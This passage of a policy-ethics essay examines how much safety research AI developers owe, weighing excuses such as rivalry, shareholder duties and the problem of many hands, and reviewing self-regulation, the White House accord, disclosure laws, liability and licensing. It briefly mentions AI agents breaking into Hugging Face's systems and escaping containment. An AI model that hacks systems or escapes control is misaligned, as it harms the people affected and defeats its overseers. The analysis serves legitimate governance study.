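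Besides the delay, the essay contained a call for legislation that some critics think would protect established companies. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes one of these critics, Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video start-up, as saying that such rules let incumbents "close the club behind them". An investor who agreed with him might have bought the shares for that reason.

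Even a rise caused entirely by the delay would show only that investors expected higher profits. They might have thought that better security would protect Anthropic's trade secrets, which benefits shareholders whether or not anyone else becomes safer. We can conclude only that announcing a six-week delay did not obviously ruin the company's value. That is weak evidence against the claim that investors will never tolerate any delay, and we can't infer from it how they would react to a delay of a year.

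### What the record shows about voluntary action

The companies' voluntary steps count for something, but most came late, and nobody outside the companies could enforce them. OpenAI slowed down only after the Hugging Face break-in. In *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, Albergotti (2026) treats the August pause as a response to this failure of containment. Almost any firm would repair a fault after it had hurt somebody, so the pause is weak evidence that OpenAI would act on a danger before it caused harm.

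Anthropic's November delay is better evidence, because Amodei says that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted it. The year's incidents still had some influence, since in September he cited the Hugging Face break-in as one of two reasons his views on pacing had hardened. But acting on a rival's accident is much closer to what the duty demands than waiting for one's own.

The companies can undo all of these steps without anyone's permission. Anthropic decides when its security and alignment are good enough to resume, how long the 14-day wait lasts and when the transferred staff go back. This is a practical concern, since Anthropic withdrew an earlier public pledge in February. Employees could resign and customers could leave, but nobody could make the company keep its old policy. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and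 calls voluntary commitments by frontier laboratories the weakest institutional design among them. This is one analyst's judgement, but it is hard to dispute by his criterion of accountability, which requires that an outside body can see what a company does, make it justify itself and impose consequences.

Some reversals will be justified, but outsiders will struggle to tell which, because a company with a good reason to resume training would make much the same announcement as one that has merely lost patience.

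It is hardest to assess whether rivals follow, because the November steps are so recent. Amodei has long argued that a responsible company at the frontier can raise standards elsewhere. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes him asking people who join Anthropic because of some good practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since researchers are scarce, but he offers only his own recollection as evidence.

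Rivals have so far shown little sign of following suit on slowing down. PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI's pause in August with Meta, which was speeding up. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that over Labor Day weekend in September, OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research, while its chief scientist expressed hope that the industry would slow down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Because those releases came before Amodei's essay, they show only that earlier calls for restraint had not stopped Google, not that it rejected his example.

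In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check whether the company followed its own safety practices, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. If both companies kept it, outsiders could learn how many staff moved to alignment research, what share of computing power went to safety and whether anyone broke the 14-day rule. But thezvi writes that the companies have not fully kept the promise. They have let evaluators in and deserve some credit for that, but they are withholding full access, partly to protect their intellectual property. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic for a review in the autumn, and according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

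## Excuses for falling short: rivals, shareholders and divided labour

A company that has done less safety research than it was obliged to do may still have a good answer to its critics. In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished justifications from excuses. Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility for what he did but denies that it was wrong, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was wrong but denies that he was fully to blame. Many answers only explain why something happened, without justifying or excusing it.

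The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who breaks into a locked cabin during a blizzard and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker has a justification. If the wind had thrown him through the window, he would have an excuse. If he had broken in because he was bored, his boredom would explain the break-in but neither justify nor excuse it. Feinberg thought that even the justified hiker owes the owner for the furniture, and Hansson and Peterson describe residual obligations of the same kind. So a company that was right to build AI quickly may still owe research to the people it put at risk.

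Much of what people in the industry say about their own conduct explains it but doesn't justify it. Ethics Unwrapped repeats a story about a senior employee at an AI start-up who thought there was a 50% chance that AI would end life as we know it. When asked how he could go on building it, he said that in the meantime "I get to have a nice house and car". Knowing his motive is useful to anyone designing incentives, but the motive doesn't justify his work.

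### What "cannot" means

Companies often say that they cannot do more because of their rivals. But a company that forgoes safety research because it would reduce profits by $2 billion is able to do the research and chooses the profit instead. Few people would accept the same excuse from a factory that dumped solvent in a river because proper disposal was expensive.

Bankruptcy is a harder case because employees would lose their jobs and investors their savings, and many of them may have done nothing wrong. But unlike a person, a company has no right to life, and a factory that can stay in business only by poisoning its neighbours should close. A developer can also choose not to build more dangerous systems. The threat of bankruptcy may be a reason to blame its managers less, but it does not make the risk to outsiders permissible.

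How the company got into difficulty also matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash at $131 billion. Anthropic (2026) then announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion in total. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the company planned to place another $26 billion of shares with companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The cash and share sales together come to less than a third of $800 billion, so Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing, and a serious loss of customers could eventually threaten it. But Anthropic chose to take on those commitments, so they don't excuse it for falling short on safety, just as a lorry driver's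 promise of an impossible delivery time doesn't excuse speeding.

### When the whole industry falls short

A company may also say that it does as much as its competitors. An American court rejected a similar defence in 1932. In 1928, two tugs, the Montrose and the T. J. Hooper, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Judge Learned Hand (1932), in *The T. J. Hooper*, reports the trial judge's finding that radios would have brought the tugs weather warnings in time to take shelter. Few tug owners on that coast supplied radios, but Hand's court still held the tugs' owner liable. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a database entry on the case, collects later rulings that quote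 his reasons.

Hand accepted that common practice is usually prudent, so it is still some evidence of what a company should do. It is weaker evidence when some competitors already do better. Petersen reports that in *The T.J. Hooper*, four other tugs in the area had radios, heard the warnings and anchored safely. Some AI developers have likewise published safety commitments that others lack.

Hand was writing about "new and available devices". The tug owner could have bought a radio and wasn't expected to invent one. The ruling therefore supports a duty to apply existing safety methods more directly than it supports a duty to advance them. The asbestos ruling offers more direct support for a duty to advance them, because it demanded research in proportion to the danger. Together, the two cases suggest that a developer can't settle how much research it owes by pointing to how little its rivals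 do.

### "Someone else would build it anyway"

The philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who needs work and hears of a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he turns it down, a keener man will take it and work faster. George's refusal would protect nobody and might make things worse, while his family would go without the income. This is a strong form of the replaceability argument. A developer can similarly argue that if it stopped, a rival would train an equivalent model within months and the public would be no safer.

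The argument seems to excuse too much. A hired killer is still a murderer even if his employer had a second killer ready to kill the victim if he refused. Every company in a race can also use the argument at once. If five companies each say that the other four would carry on, then by this argument none of them is responsible for a danger they are creating together. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if that act alone makes no difference.

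Replacement is also rarely complete. If a leading company left, some of its researchers would retire or do something else, and rivals would need time to absorb the rest. Rivals would also lose a competitor whose discoveries they could copy. If rivals made up 80% of the lost work, 20% would still go undone, and even a three-month delay would give safety researchers more time. So anyone using the argument needs to estimate how much of the work others would do, how soon and how carefully.

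Even if the replaceability argument succeeds, it justifies building AI but not neglecting safety research, because if one company fails to invent a safety method, its rivals may have no reason to invent it either. The argument applies to safety research only indirectly, when that research uses chips and staff the company needs to keep up with its rivals.

### Would a careful company do more good in front?

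Many companies would say that they are better than whoever would replace them. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), Anthropic's founders believe that the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. A company at the frontier can study the most capable models before anyone else has them and attract good researchers, and governments may listen to it. All this might be lost if a less careful company took its place. This is a justification, since the company claims that putting speed ahead of some safety work is right.

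William Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, sets out the reasoning behind such claims. He worked at OpenAI for three years, including on the Superalignment team. The reasoning goes:

1. An action would be bad, considering only its effects on others.
2. It gives the company a better chance of winning the race.
3. The world would be better off if this company won than if its rival did.
4. That benefit outweighs the harm.

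Most of the difficulty lies in the fourth step. Suppose that staying in the race raises a company's chance of building the first very powerful system by 20 percentage points, all at one rival's expense. The company's system would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the rival's would have a 30% chance. Staying in lowers the total risk by 0.2 × 10, or 2 percentage points. But if the company's presence also makes everyone hurry, adding 3 points to the risk whoever wins, the world would be safer if the company dropped out. Saunders suggests that the benefits should perhaps be ten times the harms, to allow for mistakes in the calculation. By that standard, the hurry could add no more than 0.2 points.

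Nobody can measure these quantities well, but some evidence bears on them.

| What has to be true | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The company uses its lead to be careful | It slows down or does more safety research when it is ahead | It uses each lead to start the next model sooner |
| Less careful rivals are close behind | Recent, independently checked estimates of their progress and safeguards | Rumours, or rivals that keep up only by copying the company |
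| Its presence does not speed up the race | Rivals keep to their schedules when it releases a model | Rivals bring their own releases forward |
| Its safety research needs frontier models | Important results that outsiders could not have obtained | Results that universities can match with small open models |
| It would leave the race if the reasons for racing disappeared | Conditions for stopping that it published in advance | Conditions that it changes when they become inconvenient |

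Saunders takes the last row from the history of the atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared Germany would build a bomb first, and resigned once it was clear that Germany would not. Saunders thinks an AI company could leave the race without closing if it stopped making its models more capable and worked on making the existing ones more reliable. He also warns companies against hurrying because they assume, without having checked, that a rival is close.

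The record gives the claim only partial support. Anthropic's trial of automated safety research on an unreleased model needed frontier access, and its November delay came while rivals were close. But its February policy made a pause depend on a significant lead, which it may never have if frontier companies stay within a few months of each other. Rivals also show little sign of slowing down with it. For now, a company relying on this justification should at least publish the conditions under which it would stop racing.

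### Friedman's argument and Heath's reply

In an essay for *The New York Times Magazine* in 1970, the economist Milton Friedman argued that managers have no business spending company money on social causes. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A manager works for the company's owners and should do what they want.
2. They generally want as much profit as possible, within the law and ethical custom.
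3. A manager who spends more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's interests require is using other people's money for a public purpose.
4. This amounts to imposing a tax and deciding how to spend it, which is a job for elected governments.
5. So the manager should pursue profit within the rules and leave public purposes to others.

The democratic part of this argument is strong. Nobody elected the head of an AI company to decide how much of society's wealth to spend on preventing disasters, and shareholders can give their own dividends to safety research.

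But the third step treats reducing a danger as a gift to the public. If I may not poison my neighbour's well, I can't authorise a manager to do it for me. Similarly, if a developer owes research to the people it endangers, its shareholders were never entitled to the money that the research costs. The argument better supports the claim that an AI company need not fund unrelated causes, such as an orchestra.

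Joseph Heath argues in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) that society lets companies pursue profit because competition normally makes them serve other people, by offering better products at lower prices. This works only under certain conditions. For example, companies must not push their costs onto outsiders, and buyers must be able to tell what they are buying. When these conditions fail, a company can profit without doing anyone any good, and the usual justification for seeking profit disappears. Heath concludes that companies should not take advantage of such market failures, even when the law allows it.

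The hazard externality and customers' inability to judge whether a model is safe are both market failures of this kind. On Heath's view, a developer can't appeal to its shareholders' interests to defend profits made by leaving these dangers to others.

Applying Heath's rule to safety research raises two difficulties. First, economists have long known that when a market has several failures, correcting one can make matters worse. If a careful company stops exploiting a market failure and its customers move to a reckless rival, the total danger may rise. Second, the rule forbids a company from pushing its costs onto others, but does not require it to supply knowledge that everyone can use. It therefore gives good support for research into the hazards of a company's own models, but less for research that would mainly make rivals' models safer.

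### What a public listing changes

Anthropic's legal form weakens the shareholder excuse further. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its board must weigh shareholders' returns, the company's public purpose and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this gives the directors legal latitude, so they can spend money on safety even when it reduces returns. The law does not specify how much weight each interest should get or what share of spending must go to safety.

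Friedman's essay allowed for owners who set up a company for a purpose other than profit, such as running a hospital or a school. Anthropic is not a charity, but its investors knew about its public purpose. Its prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to a Los Angeles Times commentary, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). A manager who spends money on that purpose is therefore doing something the shareholders agreed to.

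The shareholders also could not easily stop him. A trust whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. According to the Los Angeles Times commentary, ordinary shareholders have no voice and must trust the founders to do the right thing. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's accountability, but founders with this much control cannot easily claim that shareholders forced them to cut safety research. The trust may not be able to force them to do more, either. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

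The listing did make it easier to challenge the board in court. Under Delaware law, shareholders normally need to hold 2% of the shares between them to sue over how directors balance the three interests. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is the smaller amount. WGCU reports that the offering valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion, so 2% would be about $30 billion. A small fund could now sue if it thought the board had neglected safety or profits. The case would be hard to win, since courts generally accept informed decisions by directors who have no conflict of interest. People who own no shares cannot use this rule, even if they are in great danger.

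Shareholders can also put pressure on the company by selling. A low share price would make raising money for computing power more expensive and shares less attractive to staff as pay. So far investors have tolerated the pretraining delay. The prospectus disclosed it, yet Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78. That makes it hard to believe that investors would forbid such a delay, though it doesn't show that they wanted one.

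Anthropic's IPO filing also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Investors who read the warning can decide not to invest, but it doesn't give them or anyone else a way to avoid the existential risk.

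### The problem of many hands

Hundreds of people may work on one model. Someone who cleaned part of the training data may not know what the finished model can do, and could not have stopped its release. If the model causes harm, it seems unfair to blame her, and the same may be true of everyone else involved. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Her main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. Software errors, missing hardware safeguards, poor testing and the manufacturer's slow response to complaints all contributed, so no one person's mistake explains the deaths.

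Nissenbaum did not conclude that nobody was accountable. Blame doesn't have to shrink as more people share it. If two people push a car over a cliff with someone inside, each is fully guilty of murder. The excuse is even weaker for the company, because it decided how to divide the work. If nobody on its staff was responsible for finding out whether the whole system was safe, the company should have given someone that job.

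*Excuses, excuses* (Griffin, Green and Welie, 2025) examines how this affects individual developers. Tricia Griffin and her co-authors combined philosophical work on professional roles and moral agency with existing studies in which developers talked about their responsibilities. Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame* (2025), a summary of the paper, says they used 12 such studies and identified four excuses:

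- **Intention.** Developers say they are responsible only for the uses they intended. Griffin and colleagues answer that someone who can foresee misuse should at least design against it.
- **Ignorance.** Developers say that they can't predict how others will use a system. The answer is that the people who choose and prepare its data are among the best placed to anticipate problems.
- **Compulsion.** Developers say that managers make the decisions. Griffin and colleagues accept that the pressure is real, but point out that developers often have discretion over a model's settings and performance thresholds.
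- **Inevitability.** Developers say that some harm always comes with progress. But if they know harm is coming, they have more reason to prepare for it.

These replies seem right about foreseeable problems, though ignorance is a better excuse for problems when nobody could have foreseen them. Frontier models often surprise their developers, so a researcher may honestly not have expected a particular failure, but she still had reason to expect failures of some kind.

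Griffin and colleagues also looked for three conditions of moral agency, which they drew from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Developers must see themselves as more than their job, have a community with whom they can discuss their choices, and work somewhere that lets them act on their conclusions. Many developers felt responsible for more than their assigned tasks, but they often lacked such a community and the freedom to act. Some had stopped raising concerns because they expected managers to ignore them. A few had deliberately written poor code when asked for something unethical.

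A review of this kind can show that developers use these excuses, but it is a poor way to measure how often. The people interviewed also worked on many kinds of software and may differ from researchers at frontier companies, who have more power to bargain with their employers. Still, the general finding fits the interviews with 27 AI engineers reported in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. These engineers often thought that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were outside their control or not their job. They built systems from other people's software and passed the results on to others.

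### What an individual researcher owes

In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, an interview about her doctoral thesis, Griffin says that legal responsibility should stay with companies and their chief executives, while individual developers should have to account for their choices. This division seems reasonable. A junior researcher can't decide how many chips go to safety, so she isn't to blame if too few do. But she can find out what her work is for, report the dangers she sees and refuse to mislead the people who test the model.

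Saunders' time at OpenAI shows that employees can change a company's policy by speaking up. An early draft of the company's safety framework left open whether OpenAI would release a model that it knew to be at the highest level of risk. He and several colleagues argued that the company should commit to not releasing models at the two highest levels unless it could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted that commitment. He had less success changing how the company made decisions, and eventually resigned.

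He advises watching for warning signs, such as managers who withhold important information or never seriously consider alternatives to racing. If a researcher can no longer follow her own principles, he thinks leaving is the safest default. But many or all of the people who had argued for the commitment later left OpenAI too, so the company lost the employees most likely to object if it weakened the policy.

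Whether a researcher should leave may therefore depend on what she works on. Someone who makes models more capable slows that work a little by leaving. If a safety researcher leaves, the company may lose important work, unless it was ignoring that work. She may also be able to continue it elsewhere, although she would probably lose access to unreleased models.

Saunders says that OpenAI threatened to take vested shares, in some cases worth millions of dollars, from departing employees who criticised the company. OpenAI withdrew these terms after the public found out. A threat like that partly excuses employees for staying silent, but it does not excuse the company that made it. The excuse is stronger for someone with a family to support than for someone who is already rich.

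### When others do not do their share

Suppose the leading company puts 5% of its computing power into safety research, but it and its rivals all ought to put in 15%. By Gan's formula, tripling the share would remove about 31% of the hazard that would otherwise remain after a year. If every company did this, each would give up computing power worth, say, $3 billion, and the leader would stay in front. But the rivals refuse, so if the leader goes ahead alone, it will lose its lead and another $6 billion of business.

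Liam Murphy, in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), argues that other people's failure to help should not increase the sacrifice that morality demands of us. If ten people should each give $100 to famine relief and nine give nothing, the tenth still owes only $100. On this view, the company must sacrifice up to the $3 billion it would lose if everyone complied. Tripling its share when others don't would cost it $9 billion. If the cost rises in proportion to the increase, $3 billion covers a third of it, so the company only has to raise its share from 5% to about 8.3%.

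The usual objection is that fairness between rescuers matters less than saving the people who need rescuing. Two children are drowning in a pond and two adults are standing beside it. Each adult should save one child, but one adult walks away. If the other can easily save both children, it would be monstrous for him to save only one and say he had done his share. He has a legitimate complaint against the man who left, but that doesn't justify letting the second child drown.

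Murphy was also writing about the general duty to help others, and his limit doesn't apply well to duties that come from creating danger. A driver has to brake for a pedestrian even if every other driver on the road is speeding. So a company can perhaps appeal to fair shares to limit what it contributes to knowledge that the whole industry will use, but it can't do so to limit what it spends on making its own models safe.

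If the company must do more than its fair share, $9 billion is not obviously too much to ask of a business worth hundreds of billions. The better reason to hesitate is that losing the lead might leave the public in more danger, but this depends on the claim about careful companies, which needs evidence. The company should also check whether it would lose its lead. In Gan's example, it could take the extra ten percentage points of computing power from the 45% that serves customers. That would cut customers' share by about 22% and leave capability research alone for now. The company would lose revenue and might have less money for chips later, but that is a smaller sacrifice than giving up the lead at once. It could also pay universities to do some of the safety research.

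A company that can't safely triple its share alone still has a duty to help establish a rule requiring all its rivals to do the same. John Rawls held in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people must help to establish just arrangements that do not yet exist, at least when this doesn't burden them too much. The case is particularly strong here because a company that slows down alone achieves only part of what a common rule would. The company could promise to move to 15% as soon as its main rivals do, and let outsiders check its figures. It could also support a law requiring the same of every company, and stop paying lobbyists who oppose such a law.

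This duty is light enough that competition is a poor excuse for neglecting it. It is also easy to abuse, because a company can call for a common rule and use the lack of one as a reason to do nothing. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, it would pace its development only if the whole industry did. That position is defensible if the company works for such a rule and meanwhile does as much safety research as it can without losing its lead. In the example, this means at least the 8.3% that Murphy would require, and probably much more if the computing power can come from the customers' share.

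## Whether outside obligations are needed, and which kind

Even if developers are neglecting a duty to do safety research, a state may have good reason not to enforce it. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that when we call an act wrong, we mean that something ought to punish it, whether the law, other people's disapproval or the wrongdoer's own conscience. He treated the choice between these as a practical matter. The law seems the right choice when three conditions hold:

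- Neglecting the duty does grave harm.
- Too few people perform it voluntarily.
- Enforcing it does more good than damage.

Some parents neglect their duty to be kind to their children, which can cause grave harm, but having officials supervise every family dinner would do more harm than good.

The severity of the harm from neglecting safety research depends on disputed probabilities, but ordinary harms such as break-ins already justify some rules. Developers' record gives little reason to rely on them to do this research voluntarily, especially on rare dangers that customers never notice. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether enforcement would help, which depends on the policy. A law that makes a company publish its test results, run more tests or delay a release may do a lot of good without leading anyone to invent a safety method. The question for each policy here is therefore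 whether it makes developers advance safety methods.

### Industry self-regulation

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American power companies realised that one careless operator could turn the public against all of them. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which experts from each company inspect the others' plants. In *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a member of INPO's advisory board credits it with making the industry safer and more profitable, and recommends it as a model for AI.

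But INPO worked alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. In 1987 the Commission closed Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept in the control room. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. The owners took INPO's criticism much more seriously once the regulator had acted.

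The chemical industry tried self-regulation without that kind of backing. American manufacturers adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes of good practice, but in the early years no outsider checked whether they did, and the industry association did not punish those that failed. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used government records of toxic emissions to compare members with other chemical companies, and found that members were improving more slowly. Companies that polluted more for their size and type of business were also more likely to join.

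That study can't show that joining made companies worse, since those that joined may have differed in other ways. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Chemical emissions are much easier to measure than AI safety, so AI companies would probably find it even easier to join such a programme and change nothing.

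There are two reasons to doubt that AI companies could copy INPO's success. American utilities in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so they could help each other run reactors better without losing customers, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. INPO also depended on companies having reason to fear the government, and a member of its advisory board thinks the American government may have lost the ability to intervene credibly. That may be changing, since *‘Beyond our control’* in The Business Times reports that Democratic victories in the November midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely.

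INPO also mainly spreads good practices that at least one operator already follows. An AI version could stop a company from skipping a test that its rivals run, but it would need its own research programme to address dangers that no company knows how to control.

Demis Hassabis has been working on a standards body for AI that would be a partnership between companies and the public sector. He stepped down as head of Google DeepMind in 2026 to concentrate on such questions. In *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Ramos objects that companies would have too much influence over how the body operates and who pays for it. She also asks who would choose the outside evaluators that Dario Amodei wants inside companies. Her objection is reasonable, but INPO's inspectors also came from the industry, and they were useful because they knew what to look for. Such a body could set research priorities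 and pool the results if someone else could punish companies that ignored it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

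1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and deals with any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

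Read literally, the promise about hacking would require new research, because nobody can yet ensure that a capable agent will never break into a system. But there is no penalty if a model does. Duball found in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no way to enforce the accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass audits that have almost nothing in common.

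Trump called the accord "morally binding", which is a fair description of a public promise. The signatories went further than they had to. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes them as accepting that every company "is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and committing to the controls whether or not the law requires them. A signatory that later denies any special responsibility will have to explain why it signed. But the accord is voluntary and sets no common limit on speed. Gan's racing model predicts that without such a limit, companies would cancel part of any gain in safety by going faster.

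In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. One advantage of self-regulation is that companies can change a shared standard in weeks when a new kind of failure appears, while Congress may take years to amend a law.

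Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, are more sceptical. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, argues that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* warned in 2024 that without enforceable standards for everyone, some companies would cut corners and leave society to bear the consequences. The history of Responsible Care supports the sceptics. A promise without penalties does least to restrain the companies most tempted to break it, and competition from those companies puts pressure on the rest.

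### Disclosure and audit laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, at most 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes all three as transparency legislation.

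SB 53 does not require developers to do safety research. Its section on research concerns CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, and gives the task of planning it to a state consortium. However, a large developer has to comply with the safety framework it publishes. If a company promised in its framework to use 20% of its computing power for alignment research, it would have a legal duty to do so. OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power to its Superalignment team carried no such duty. The company could still change its framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

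This gives companies a reason to leave ambitious promises out of the legal document. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. He worries that a company could write one account of its risks for the state and a different one for its own use.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring research. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A duty to reduce risks arguably includes finding new methods when known ones are not enough, but it is not yet known whether the Commission or the courts would agree.

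Companies can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The introduction to its safety chapter says that the best methods are still developing and that the chapter should encourage developers to advance the state of the art. This is the clearest reference to advancing safety methods in any of these texts, but it creates no measurable duty. Signing the code is also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

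None of these laws seems to require a developer to look for new safety methods, though they may help indirectly. University researchers can work on a failure once they know about it, and a company that has to describe its safeguards publicly may be embarrassed by gaps in them. Auditors could also check how much computing power a company really gave its safety team.

A legal standard based on the state of the art can also discourage invention. A company that develops a better but expensive test may then have to run it on every model. If the regulator makes its rivals run the test too, the company doesn't fall behind, and it may even gain because it already knows how to run it. Whether such a standard encourages research therefore depends on how quickly regulators require every company to adopt an improvement.

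### Liability and insurance

AI companies already face some legal liability. Khan points out in *Slippery slop* that laws on defective products and negligence apply to them, and that several judges have let such cases proceed past the initial stage. Duball reports that plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

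How much liability encourages research depends on the rule. Suppose a company takes every known precaution and its models are still expected to cause $900 million of harm a year. For $200 million, it could develop a method that reduces the harm to $500 million. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only for harm caused by its carelessness. If courts treat known precautions as reasonable care, the company pays nothing either way and has no financial reason to do the research. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even when it was careful, so the research would save it $400 million a year, well above the $200 million cost. A negligence rule could have the same effect if courts treated a failure to do research as careless, as the court did in *Borel* for a failure to test asbestos.

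Neither rule works well for disasters that do more damage than the company can pay for. Suppose an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, so research that halves the chance is worth $500 million a year to the public. But a company worth $500 billion can pay for only a twentieth of the damage before it goes bankrupt, so the research is worth only $25 million a year to the company.

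Gabriel Weil (2024) suggests a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. If a smaller accident shows that a company risked a much larger disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster that didn't happen. This might apply to cases like the Hugging Face break-in. However, a court would have to estimate how close the company came to catastrophe, which would be difficult.

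Compulsory insurance would guarantee some money for victims, and the American nuclear industry shows how it could also encourage companies to share safety methods. Reactor owners must insure their own sites, and after a serious accident at anyone's plant, every owner may have to contribute more than $100 million for each of its reactors. This gives each company a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. If AI developers had to pay into a similar pool, a developer that had found a good way to stop agents escaping would save money when its rivals used it too. But the nuclear pool comes to only about $16 billion, and the law limits the owners' liability to that amount. The Japanese government has put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at around ten times as much.

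Some proposals would reduce developers' liability in return for good practice. Liccardo, in *AI doesn't need a regulator, it needs a referee*, describes his bill to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) decide what the industry's best safety practices are. A company whose model met them for a particular kind of risk, such as cybersecurity, would not be liable for that risk under state law. CAISI would make the requirements stricter as practices improved.

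This could reward invention, because a company that found a better method might raise the standard above what its rivals do and expose them to lawsuits. But a company that already met the standard would have less to gain from further research, since victims could no longer sue it. And if the entire industry lagged, as the tugboat owners did with radios, best practice could be poor and still protect every company from lawsuits. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei says that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and that neither regulation nor liability is enough without the other.

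### Licences and the power to block

A licensing system requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a powerful model. By itself, this only slows them down. It makes them advance safety methods if their current methods won't get them a licence and they believe better ones would.

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 worked this way. It required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions by 90% within about five years, although they had no proven means of doing so. From 1975 they fitted catalytic converters to most new American cars, but they still needed more time to meet the full standards, and the government postponed the deadlines more than once.

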